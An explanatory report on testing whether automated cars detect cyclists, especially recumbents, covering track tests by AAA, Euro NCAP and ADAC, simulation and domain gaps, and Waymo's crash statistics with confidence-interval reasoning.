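The product page for 4activeSystems' cyclist target, *4activeBS-adult*, lists real tyres, spokes and a frame that looks metallic. Euro NCAP has also approved a target from AB Dynamics, which supplied results from back-to-back tests.

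The matching makes the target a good substitute only for an ordinary cyclist. ISO's standard allows the rider's torso to lean from 0 to 50 degrees, which covers most postures on an upright bicycle, but it has no version with a reclined recumbent rider, a second rider, a cargo box or a third wheel. The same method could produce such targets. For example, a laboratory could measure people on recumbents, set limits around the results and build a target to match.

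### AAA's test with a crossing cyclist

The American motoring club AAA tested three cars with supervised driver assistance and described each run in its *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2022). Each car made five runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) with its assistance system on. In each run, a target started 30 metres to the right of the car's path and crossed at 15 km/h, timed to meet the middle of the car's front.

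| Car | Collisions | Time left when the car signalled a detection | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Santa Fe (2021) | 0 of 5 | 0.8 s | 0.9–1.5 m |
| Tesla Model 3 (2020) | 0 of 5 | 1.2 s | 0.1–0.7 m |
| Subaru Forester (2021) | 5 of 5 | No detection | None |

The Forester neither warned the driver nor braked in any of its runs. AAA disqualified two runs because the driver touched the brake pedal in the last half-second, but the car hit the target in all three of the others. After the first collision, the team drove the car at a stationary dummy car to check its emergency braking. The Forester braked, so the system was working but didn't respond to a crossing cyclist.

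AAA's press release *Consumer Skepticism Toward Active Driving Features Justified* (2022) reports 5 collisions in 15 runs, or 33 percent. That figure is correct but misleading, because one car collided in all five of its runs and the other two never collided. If all 15 runs had carried the same risk, the five collisions would have fallen on a single car only about once in 1,000 times.

The result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Subaru responded that it had improved the system for the 2022 Forester (White, 2022, *Vehicles With Assisted Driving Systems Struggle With Collision Tests*).

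The two successful cars had little margin. The target was moving in the open for about eight seconds, but both cars began to brake only in roughly the last second. In all ten runs, AEB stopped them, rather than the smoother braking that keeps a distance from traffic ahead. Braking late can make sense, because a cyclist who is still several metres from the car's path may well stop, but it works only at low speed. The Santa Fe began braking about 0.84 seconds before the predicted impact, at an average of about 8 metres per second squared. If it braked the same way at 60 km/h, it would hit the cyclist at about 27 km/h. AAA didn't test higher speeds because the target couldn't withstand the impacts, but it expected the cars to do worse.

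In a second test the target rode ahead of the car at 24 km/h, near the edge of the lane, while the car approached from behind at about 72 km/h. There were no collisions in 15 runs, but the Santa Fe's results varied widely. It signalled a detection 90 metres from the target in one run and only 25 metres away in another. In the latter run it braked so late that its front drew level with the middle of the bicycle, 8 centimetres to the side. AAA correctly counted this as a run without a collision, but it was a near miss.

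### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car has an unknown chance p of failing on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a car completes n test runs without a failure, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 3/n on its failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. A car with a failure rate above that limit would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing all n runs without a failure. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, though it slightly overstates the limit when n is small.

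| Runs without a failure | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 15 | Above 18% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

The Tesla's five clean runs with a crossing cyclist are therefore compatible with a failure rate of four in ten. That rate may be acceptable for AEB, but it would be far too high for a driverless car. If a robotaxi fleet had to brake for 10,000 crossing cyclists a day, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one failure a day.

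Testing for a rate that low on a track is impractical. At ten minutes per run, 30,000 runs of one manoeuvre with one type of bicycle would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one car are not. They share the same software, sensors, dummy, track and usually weather, so misses tend to repeat from run to run, much as they do from frame to frame. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent runs the results are worth:

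effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per car and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same car, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In AAA's crossing test, each car either always stopped or never did, so ρ was close to 1 and the 15 runs were equivalent to about 15 ÷ (1 + 4) = 3 independent runs. If all three cars had passed every run, the result would have been closer to three independent passes than to 15, and three passes rule out only the possibility that more than 63 percent of such car models fail.

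Varying the angle, the light, the clothing or the bicycle is usually more useful than testing more cars of the same model, because those cars run the same software. Repeated runs still have some value, as the Santa Fe's runs behind a cyclist showed, because they reveal how consistently a car performs under nominally identical conditions.

Small tests are much better at finding large differences than slight ones. A car might stop for an upright target in all five runs and hit a recumbent target in all five. If the type of bicycle made no difference and five of the ten runs ended in collisions, all five would involve the recumbent once in 252 times. An afternoon of testing could therefore show whether a car has a serious problem with recumbents, but not whether it misses one in a thousand.

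### Euro NCAP's cyclist tests

Euro NCAP awards points for avoiding cyclists in various situations. Most are in its frontal collisions protocol, and its *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) adds two more.

| Situation | Car's speed (km/h) | Cyclist's speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist crosses from the near side | 10–60 | 15 |
| Cyclist crosses from the near side, from behind an obstruction | 10–60 | 10 |
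| Cyclist crosses from the far side | 10–60 | 20 |
| Cyclist rides ahead in the same direction | 20–80 | 15 or 20 |
| Car turns across a cyclist's path | 10–25 | 15 |
| Car moves off as a hidden cyclist crosses | From standstill | 10–20 |
| Occupant opens a door as a cyclist passes | Parked | 10–20 |

The turning tests include the right hook. In one version, the cyclist would hit the side of the car about a quarter of the way back from its front. The car earns the points only if it avoids the collision completely, so this version tests whether it detects a rider who comes up alongside.

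The rider isn't especially close to the car, however. Before the turn, the target's path is 3.25 metres from the car's centre line, or about 2.3 metres from the side of a car 1.8 metres wide. A cyclist in a narrow bike lane may be less than half that distance from the car's side, and at that range the car's body hides more of her from sensors mounted high up.

In the door test, the cyclist target passes 1 metre from the side of a parked car, with another car parked behind it to block part of the view. Testers first check whether the car gives any information about the approaching target. On a second pass, they operate the driver's door about two seconds before the target reaches it, when the target is 5.5 to 11 metres away, depending on its speed. The car can respond with a warning or by holding the door shut. A good rating for a family car isn't evidence that a robotaxi can warn its passengers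 or hold their doors shut.

The manufacturer predicts how its car will perform at each combination of speed and position. For each type of frontal test, the laboratory checks only five combinations, chosen at random from those where the manufacturer claims some success. With six types of frontal cyclist test, that makes about 30 runs. Because the selection is random, the manufacturer can't tune its car for only those runs.

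The rules for repeats are generous, though. If a car falls short of its predicted result in an ordinary run, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if it achieves the predicted result in both. Under this rule, a car that fails 30 percent of its runs in a particular test will pass that test about 85 percent of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7²).

Manufacturers have also learned what the tests contain. In Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*, a Euro NCAP representative concedes that "there is a formula to get five stars" and that everyone knows it. Since 2026 the organization has therefore added variations to the basic tests. On the track, the laboratory can change the cyclist's speed by a few kilometres per hour, change the angle of the path by up to 20 degrees or start the cyclist closer to the car.

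None of these track variations changes the bicycle. All the cyclist tests use the adult target, not ISO's child cyclist. Euro NCAP lists "type" and "appearance" among the variations a car should handle. Its example of a different type is a powered standing scooter, and appearance covers colour, accessories and shape, which could include a cargo box or a recumbent frame. But manufacturers use their own recordings from the road, rather than track tests, to show that a car can handle these two variations.

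Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) requires manufacturers to provide, for each variation, at least three video clips of three to five seconds in which the system classifies the road user. They must also declare that the car's strategy for avoiding a collision stays the same. The form has spaces for detection rates and classification accuracy, but manufacturers can leave out commercially sensitive figures, and Euro NCAP sets no minimum score. It says it aims to check that a company has made reasonable efforts at validation, not to rank companies by their results.

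Three clips can show that a system has recognized a cargo bike at least once, but not how often it fails to, because the manufacturer chooses the clips. Manufacturers also have little incentive to do more. Under the protocol's scoring formula, claiming good performance across different appearances earns about 0.11 of the 10 points for frontal cyclist tests.

### Changing the dummy's clothing

Two sets of night-time tests show how much appearance can matter. Both used pedestrian dummies, so they are only indirect evidence about cyclists.

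Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested how clothing and street lighting affect automatic braking for a pedestrian dummy. They tested the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), the dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognize a walking person's movement.

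Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* describes tests in which cars approached a crossing dummy at 25 mph. The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and the CX-5 in 88 percent, while the Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed when the dummy's clothing had reflective strips.

The CR-V and CX-5 had such high overall failure rates that they must often have hit the dummy in other clothing too, so reflective material was only part of their problem. The Forester's result shows that a production car could handle the same clothing. Track results can also go out of date quickly. A Forester two model years older had failed to detect AAA's cyclist every time, although that test used a different target and different conditions.

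In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published a test that better isolates the effect of clothing. Its engineers found the highest speed at which each of six cars could avoid a dummy in ordinary clothes at night, then changed the clothing and compared the results with that speed. The cars were a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra.

| Dummy | Result |
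|---|---|
| Adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest | All six cars avoided it |
| Adult in standard reflective workwear | Nearly all detected it too late or not at all |
| Child in dark clothing | All six cars detected it |
| Child in reflective clothing with a school bag | Nearly all failed |

Because ADAC tested each car at the limit of its ability, even a slightly slower response could have caused a collision. That could make the clothing's effect look larger than it would at lower speeds. But Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* reports that some cars didn't brake at all for the child in reflective clothing, which a small delay can't explain. Some of the six cars had only cameras and some had both cameras and radar, so the problem isn't confined to one type of sensor.

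ADAC suspects that the sensors registered the dummy but the software failed to classify it as a person, though it didn't establish the cause for any particular car. In dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, a spokesman says the club's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground are the cause, such as those on work trousers or on the clothes of a child riding a bicycle. If they are right, cyclists may be affected too, since many wear reflective ankle bands and have pedal reflectors. The recommended clothing for the standard cyclist target is non-reflective, so a good score with it isn't much reassurance for cyclists who wear reflectors.

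ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing at night. Human drivers notice it much sooner, and the club considers that benefit far larger than the added risk that emergency braking will fail.

A car that stops for the standard upright bicycle in a test may not stop for a recumbent. All six of ADAC's cars could avoid a dummy in dark clothes, but most of them failed when the same kind of dummy wore something else. Changing from an upright bicycle to a recumbent is arguably a bigger change, because it alters the rider's outline, height and posture. Cars might still pass, since an unusual outline may confuse software less than bright strips in the dark. ADAC's method would be a good way to find out. Testers would use the upright target to establish what a car can do, then change only the bicycle.

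### Developers' private tracks

Companies that build driverless cars also test on tracks, either their own or shared ones such as GoMentum Station in California, where AAA ran its tests. They publish little about the results. Waymo, for example, reports more than 20,000 track scenarios but doesn't give a pass rate with that figure.

The total of 20,000 is good evidence of effort but is of almost no use for estimating how often the cars fail to detect a tandem, because it covers many kinds of scenario and the company has presumably changed its software many times along the way. If all 20,000 had instead been independent runs of one software version with crossing cyclists, and the car had passed every one, the rule of three would put its failure rate in that scenario below about 1 in 6,700.

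A private track would be a particularly good place to measure that, and the company would need a special dummy only for tests in which the car might hit it. To measure detection, people could ride real recumbents, tandems and handcycles past a stationary or slow-moving car at a safe distance, including alongside its doors. The company could record how far away the software first detected each rider, how often it lost track of them and how it classified them. Twenty riders of each type would be enough to reveal a large gap in detection between these bicycles and upright ones, and the company could publish the results without giving away how its software works.

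## What simulated tests can show

A computer can run a virtual recumbent bicycle past a detector thousands of times a day, at any distance, angle or height. This helps testers find the conditions in which detection starts to fail. But simulation doesn't reliably measure how often a real car would miss a real recumbent, because detectors respond differently to simulated and real sensor data. Some simulators can't reveal perception failures because they don't simulate the sensors.

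### Object lists and replayed drives

The simplest simulators give the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, a finished list of the objects around the car. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Waymo built from more than 250 hours of recorded driving. It supplies the position, heading, speed and bounding box of every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. It leaves out simulated cameras and lidar because it is meant for studying driving behaviour. The planner always receives the exact position of any recumbent bicycle on the list, so a car whose detector missed every recumbent on the road could still pass every test.

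However, users can restrict what the planner receives. A researcher could delete a cyclist from the planner's list of objects for half a second and check whether the car still gives her space. This would test how the car responds to a missed detection, but the researcher would have to guess when such misses happen.

Other simulators replay recorded drives. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains how Waymo worked out what a car would have done if its human operator hadn't taken over. The simulator starts the driving software from the car's position and speed just before the takeover and feeds it the recorded sensor data. It then checks whether the car's simulated path overlaps the recorded position of anyone else.

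A replay can reveal a real missed detection because the detector processes real sensor data. But that data was recorded along the path the car actually took. If the operator braked and the simulated car doesn't, the recording soon stops matching the simulated car's position.

In the replay of the cyclist's fall in Phoenix, which Waymo described in 2021, the car also moved over to give the cyclist more room before the fall, while the rider was still on the pavement. That suggests the software had already detected the rider, though this is evidence about only one cyclist.

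Waymo gives the example of adding a cyclist or speeding up the riders in a scene from the Wiggle, a zigzag cycling route in San Francisco, where a car slowed for two pairs of cyclists, one on each side. These changes are harder to test than the fall because the car's sensors never recorded the extra cyclist. Engineers must either add her to the object list, which bypasses the detector, or generate sensor data for her. The same problem arises with a faster rider, who is no longer where the sensors recorded her. Waymo doesn't say which method it used, so the examples don't show that its detector would have found the added or faster riders.

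Waymo is clearer about its collision avoidance tests, in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to respond urgently. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the company builds these simulations from track or road recordings, or from simulated sensor data. Waymo wants the sensor data to be realistic because perception errors can change how the car responds in an emergency. It also runs some of the tests on a track to validate the simulated results.

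To pass, the car must do at least as well as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. Waymo groups scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, then applies this standard to each group. This is better than using one average over all scenarios, but a car could still pass a group of cyclist scenarios while doing poorly on those with recumbents.

### Generated camera and lidar data

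A simulator has to generate camera images and lidar points to test how a detector handles a cyclist who was never in the recording. Older simulators such as CARLA, which is widely used in research, generate them from 3D models made by artists, much as a video game does.

Scene reconstruction starts from a recording of a real drive. In one common method, Gaussian splatting, software fills a virtual street with millions of small, soft-edged blobs and adjusts them until the images or lidar scans they produce match the recording. Engineers can then move the car, remove a vehicle or insert a new one.

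Cyclists are harder to reconstruct than cars because their legs move relative to the bicycle. The method in *AutoSplat* (Khan, 2024) works only for rigid objects such as vehicles. In *URL-Sim*, Qian, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that treating pedestrians and cyclists as rigid produced ghost images and collapsed shapes. They used a standard model of the human body for pedestrians, but no such template exists for a person on a bicycle, so they trained a small network to learn how each cyclist's shape changes over time. On four scenes from the Waymo Open dataset, modelling pedestrians and cyclists this way reduced a measure of geometric error from 0.071 to 0.047. The measure covers the whole scene, and they give no separate figure for cyclists.

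A world model is a network that learns from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, and can then generate new scenes. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced one based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's version has extra training so that it also produces lidar data for the company's sensors. Engineers can describe a scene in words, place other road users in it or send the car along a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

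Waymo says reconstructed scenes become unrealistic when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, while scenes generated by its world model stay realistic. The example scenes are impressive, but Waymo has published no figures comparing its detector's performance on generated and real data.

### Building one recumbent

A developer might use a simulation to test whether its car detects a cyclist riding a recumbent bicycle beside it. Each step in building the simulation can introduce an error that makes the simulated cyclist easier or harder to detect than a real one.

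The first problem is finding a usable 3D model of a bicycle. Corral-Soto, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *3DArticCyclists*, searched a large public collection of 3D objects and found only 23 usable bicycles. They rejected the others for unrealistic shapes, stray objects or missing colours. Combining the 23 bicycles with 482 virtual people gave them 11,086 possible cyclists, but still only 23 bicycle shapes. A model can also be the wrong size. If software resized a 190-centimetre recumbent to 168 centimetres, the length of an average upright bicycle, its seat would be 12 percent too low. The developer can catch this by measuring a real recumbent and comparing it with the model.

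The simulated recumbent also needs a rider who pedals. Corral-Soto and colleagues estimated riders' poses from videos of cyclists, then adjusted the joints until the wrists, pelvis and ankles were close to the handlebar, seat and pedals. Some riders were still badly seated, or their seats were too high. On a recumbent, those contact points don't determine the angle of the rider's back, so a simulated rider could have her feet on the pedals but sit bolt upright. Comparing her with video of a real rider through a full turn of the pedals would reveal the mistake. For a radar test, the wheels and pedals must also turn at the right speed.

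The amount of laser light that comes back depends on the surface's material. *LiDARsim* (2020) attributes part of the difference between simulated and real lidar to simplified physics that ignores a surface's reflectivity and the angle at which the pulse hits it. If black tubing in the simulation reflects as well as white paint, the detector will receive points at distances where a real lidar would return none. Qian and colleagues' software uses recordings to estimate how strongly each part of a scene reflects and how often a pulse fails to return. The developer could check the result by recording a real recumbent at several distances and comparing the number and strength of the returns with those in the simulation.

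Open, spoked wheels are especially hard to simulate accurately for lidar. On a wheel 62 centimetres across with 32 spokes, each 2 millimetres thick, the spokes block about 7 percent of the circle halfway between the hub and the rim. If a simulator treats each lidar pulse as an infinitely thin line, about 7 percent of the pulses that reach that circle will hit a spoke and the rest will pass through. But a real pulse that spreads by 0.1 degrees is 3.5 centimetres wide at 20 metres, slightly wider than the gap between spokes. Part of the light hits a spoke and the rest continues, so the lidar may record the spoke, whatever is behind it, both or neither.

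Some 3D models make this worse by replacing the spokes with a picture on a flat, partly transparent disc. If the lidar simulation ignores the transparency, it treats the wheel as solid and the bicycle gets far too many points. To detect either error, the developer can place a real bicycle in front of a wall, count how many points fall on the wheels and how many on the wall, and repeat the count in simulation.

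Finally, the developer places the recumbent beside the car. The simulation has to include the car's own body, because the roof can completely block a roof-mounted lidar's view of a low rider 1 metre from the car. If the simulated lidar returns points from the recumbent's wheels at that distance, the simulation is wrong. Reconstruction can also cause errors. If the original car only followed the recumbent, its sensors never recorded the side that now faces the simulated car, and Qian and colleagues warn that large changes of viewpoint may distort such surfaces. The best check is to have someone sit on a real recumbent beside a parked car and compare each sensor's recording with the simulated version.

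### Measuring the domain gap

Even if each part looks right, the detector may respond differently to the simulated recumbent than to a real one. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real sensor data the domain gap, and the difference between a whole simulated test and a real one the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead engineers. If the simulation is too easy, the car passes a test it would fail on the road, which gives them false confidence. A simulation that is too hard or has strange visual faults causes false alarms, so they look for problems that don't exist.

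The most direct way to measure the gap is to run the same detector on real images and simulated copies of them. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) did this with 111 nuScenes scenes in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, using a reconstruction method similar in purpose to Gaussian splatting. They held back some of the real images from the reconstruction, rendered the same views and tested three camera-only detectors on both sets.

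| Detector | AP, real images | AP, rendered images | Relative drop | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 77 |

All three detectors processed the same images, yet one lost more than twice as large a share of its AP as another. A developer therefore has to measure a simulator's domain gap with its own detector rather than rely on somebody else's measurement.

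The last column shows whether the detector found the same objects in both sets. Lindström and colleagues scored the detections from the rendered images as if those from the real images were correct, then swapped the two and averaged the results. A score of 100 would mean perfect agreement. A detector can perform equally well on both sets but make different mistakes in each. If it finds 70 of 100 cyclists in the real images and 70 in the rendered ones, its recall is the same, but it might have found as few as 40 of the cyclists in both.

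The researchers also moved the simulated car sideways, as a developer might to bring it closer to a cyclist. For this test they used detectors with extra training on images that imitated the renderer's faults. BEVFormer's agreement score, which compares its detections on the rendered images with those on the original real images, fell from 77 without a shift to 68 at 1 metre and 60 at 2 metres. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since a different position can hide objects or make them harder to recognize.

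The averages cover all classes, so they don't show the gap for bicycles. That gap may well have been larger than average, because the renderer treated every moving object as rigid. The team also left out night scenes and heavy rain. Rendering has improved since 2024, but newer tests don't always include cyclists. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) compares detection in real and generated scenes only for cars, buses and trucks.

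Developers can narrow the gap by changing the detector instead of the images. When Lindström and colleagues included rendered images in FCOS3D's training, its AP on rendered test images rose from 13.5 to 23.5, while its AP on real images fell from 32.2 to 31.2. A company that does this must also use the retrained detector in its cars, or it will be testing software that its cars don't run.

Lidar has a domain gap too. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023) compares detectors on real recordings and simulated copies of the same scenes, and reports that adding noise to the virtual sensor narrowed the gap. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, found larger faults in a simulated copy of a road junction in Hannover. The copy had no walking pedestrians, its cars were too small, and real objects returned about twice as many lidar points as simulated ones. Correcting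 the size and density of the objects used in training raised the AP of two detectors on real bicycles from 4.4 and 3.5 to 7.4 and 8.2, which is still very low.

Chen and Kuo's results also show why a high realism score isn't enough. They raised the score of their simulated lidar scenes from 0.589 to 0.947, almost equal to the 0.949 that two sets of real recordings get when compared with each other. But only about 29 percent of the points came from the simulated junction. The software scattered the rest at random within small blocks of space, in numbers that matched the real recordings. The score compares the rough distribution of points, so a scene can get a nearly perfect score without containing a realistic bicycle.

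Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measured the reality gap or tried to reduce it. Only 61 reported more than one type of measure, such as perception accuracy and driving behaviour. They caution that making one part of a simulation more realistic doesn't establish that the car will pass and fail the same tests in simulation as on a real road.

### When the generator has few recumbents to learn from

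World models have an additional problem with unusual bicycles. A generator trained on very few recumbents may, when prompted for one, produce something close to an upright bicycle with a low seat. The detector will recognize that easily because it was trained on upright bicycles too, so the test can't expose the weakness with recumbents that both networks share.

Suppose 60 percent of the generated recumbents are really upright bicycles, and the detector finds 95 percent of those but only 50 percent of realistic recumbents. Its measured recall will be 77 percent (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50), although its true recall on recumbents is 50 percent. Filtering the scenes can increase the error. If the developer uses the same detector to check that each generated scene contains a bicycle, the developer will discard the recumbents that the detector misses and measure a recall of 100 percent.

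Waymo's world model should have less of this problem than a generator trained only on the company's own drives, because it is built on Genie 3, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos that probably included some recumbents. But ordinary videos contain no lidar data. The model learned to produce lidar points in Waymo's extra training, so the points it generates for a recumbent may be based on a few examples or on other kinds of object.

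The world model can also convert ordinary dashcam or phone videos into simulated camera and lidar data. Waymo could therefore start from footage of a real recumbent, which would determine much of the simulated bicycle's shape and movement, although the model would still have to infer the lidar data. Simulated recumbents are also much easier to check independently than simulated elephants or tornadoes. Waymo could record a few real recumbents with its own sensors, keep those recordings out of the model's training data and compare them with the simulated ones.

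### Simulated elephants and painted walls

In April 2026 news outlets reported that self-driving cars had failed tests with elephants and painted walls. The vehicles were virtual and ran software from research groups, not robotaxi companies. Prada (2026), in *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants*, wrote that they sometimes drove straight into obstacles they could have avoided.

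The reports are based on *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which tests whether driving software that does well in CARLA has learned general ideas, such as "don't drive into things", or only the situations it trained on. The study uses 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair has a familiar CARLA situation, and the other has the same road and traffic with one change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The changes fall into 17 types.

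Seven trained driving models were each tested three times. Their success rate fell by an average of 22.8 percent on the altered routes. The table shows the four models that drove reliably on the familiar routes, along with a rule-based program that receives full information from the simulator.

| Model | Input | Success, familiar routes | Success, altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
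| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based program | Full simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The last row shows that nearly all the altered routes were possible to complete. PlanT 2.0 receives the correct position of every object, so it can't fail to perceive one, yet it had the largest drop. Much of the problem was therefore in deciding how to respond to unfamiliar situations. For example, removing the traffic cones from some roadworks reduced PlanT's score there from 100 to 0, because it had apparently learned to steer around cones instead of around whatever blocked the road.

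All four models failed when a wall blocked the road. The wall usually had a picture of a road printed on it. TransFuser++ failed even though its lidar measures distance, so a picture can't fool it the way it might fool a camera. In other tests, large obstacles appeared clearly in the lidar data, but TransFuser++ drew no box around them.

The models handled animals better. Scores fell by only 7.2 percent on average in the group of scenarios that includes them, where the car has to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes labelled an animal as a pedestrian and put the box around its legs. By analogy, a reclined rider close to the ground might be harder to recognize than someone on an upright bicycle, though a recumbent bicycle,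 unlike an animal, has wheels and a human rider.

Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer directly to real roads. The models mostly learned to drive in CARLA, which has a limited set of objects, while a robotaxi's software learns from far more varied surroundings. But their paired design would work well for testing unusual bicycles. Researchers could keep the street, traffic and rider's path the same and change only the bicycle, from an upright to a recumbent or handcycle.

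### Finding where detection breaks

Simulation is most useful for testing combinations of conditions that would take too long to cover on a track. Ten rider heights, 12 viewing angles and 20 distances make 2,400 combinations. A track team that spent ten minutes on each would need 400 hours to test them all once. In a simulator, testers can run them all, find roughly where detection starts to fail and then test that region in finer steps.

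Simulation can also separate causes that always occur together on a real bicycle. A recumbent, for example, is both low and unusually shaped. A developer could shrink a simulated ordinary cyclist to a recumbent rider's height without changing the proportions. If the detector found the shrunken cyclist but missed the recumbent at the same distance, the recumbent's shape would be the likely cause. If it missed both, low height or small size would be a better explanation.

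Simulated tests are more trustworthy for comparing types of bicycle than for measuring absolute detection distances. If a detector finds simulated upright bicycles out to 50 metres but recumbents only to 25, the gap is worth investigating, even though the real distances may be different. The comparison can still mislead if the 3D model of the recumbent is worse than that of the upright bicycle.

Researchers can then repeat selected simulated cases on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a real self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy. They built a virtual copy of part of the GoMentum test site and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and continued. The software varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before pausing and how long she paused. The team then picked both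 safe and unsafe cases to repeat on the track.

On the track, 62.5 percent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3 percent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. The simulation was therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which track tests to run. These percentages could come from as few as 8 unsafe and 15 safe cases, so the true error rates may be quite different.

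A developer testing recumbents should likewise choose some cases that the car passed in simulation, since only those can reveal false confidence. Running more simulations can't replace this check, because a million simulated passes would give a tiny failure rate under the 3/n rule, but only for the simulated world. If the virtual wheels return too many lidar points, all million runs share that error.

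## What crashes and miles on public roads show

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer crashes per mile that injure cyclists than human drivers do. This is the best evidence that deployed robotaxis cope with ordinary cyclists. The crash record is much less useful for unusual bicycles, because their riders are too rare to affect the totals and the published crash reports rarely show what the car perceived.

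### Waymo's record with cyclists

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. They were in nine injury crashes with cyclists. The company estimates that human drivers would have been in 65 over the same distance, so its cars had 86 percent fewer. Both numbers include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

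Waymo's summary doesn't give a confidence interval for cyclists, but the count is enough to estimate one. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, a count of nine is compatible with a true average of about 4.1 to 17.1. Compared with the 65 crashes estimated for human drivers, that is a reduction of 74 to 94 percent, assuming the estimate of 65 is exactly right.

The reduction has been stable as the mileage has grown:

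| Data | Miles without a driver | Cyclist injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 56.7 million | no figure | no figure | 82% |
| To December 2025 | 170.7 million | 46 | 7 | 85% |
| To June 2026 | 271.3 million | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The 82 percent figure is for cyclists alone. Waymo's article about the 2025 study gives a separate figure for motorcyclists, also 82 percent. The December figures come from an earlier version of Waymo's safety page. Over roughly the next 100 million miles, Waymo's cars had two more injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 19 more expected of human drivers.

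This record would be hard to achieve with a detector that often missed ordinary cyclists. But some riders whom a car fails to detect will brake or swerve in time, so crash data will not include those failures.

### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

The comparison depends as much on the 65 as on the nine. Waymo calculates the human figure, known as the benchmark, in roughly these steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
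2. Count the vehicles involved and divide by the miles that all such vehicles drove there. Counting vehicles matters because a crash between two human drivers involves two of them, while Waymo's mileage covers only its own car.
3. Increase the injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, which means dividing by 0.68.
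4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common on dense city streets than in quiet suburbs.
5. Multiply the result by Waymo's own mileage.

The Waymo crashes in the comparison come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires from companies with automated cars under its Standing General Order. Waymo publishes the report numbers, so outsiders can check which crashes it included.

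The adjustment for unreported crashes is uncertain, because the share of crashes that go unreported may differ between cities and between cyclists and other road users. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 65 crashes to about 44. Waymo's nine crashes would still be 80 percent below that, with a range of 61 to 91 percent, which is a somewhat smaller reduction than with the adjustment.

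### An independent study found no clear difference for cyclists

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for the IIHS, a research group funded by insurers. The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. They read the federal reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's rate for all crashes was 68 percent lower than the human rate.

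For cyclists, however, the study found three Waymo crashes, 1.19 times the human rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62 percent lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. Three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers.

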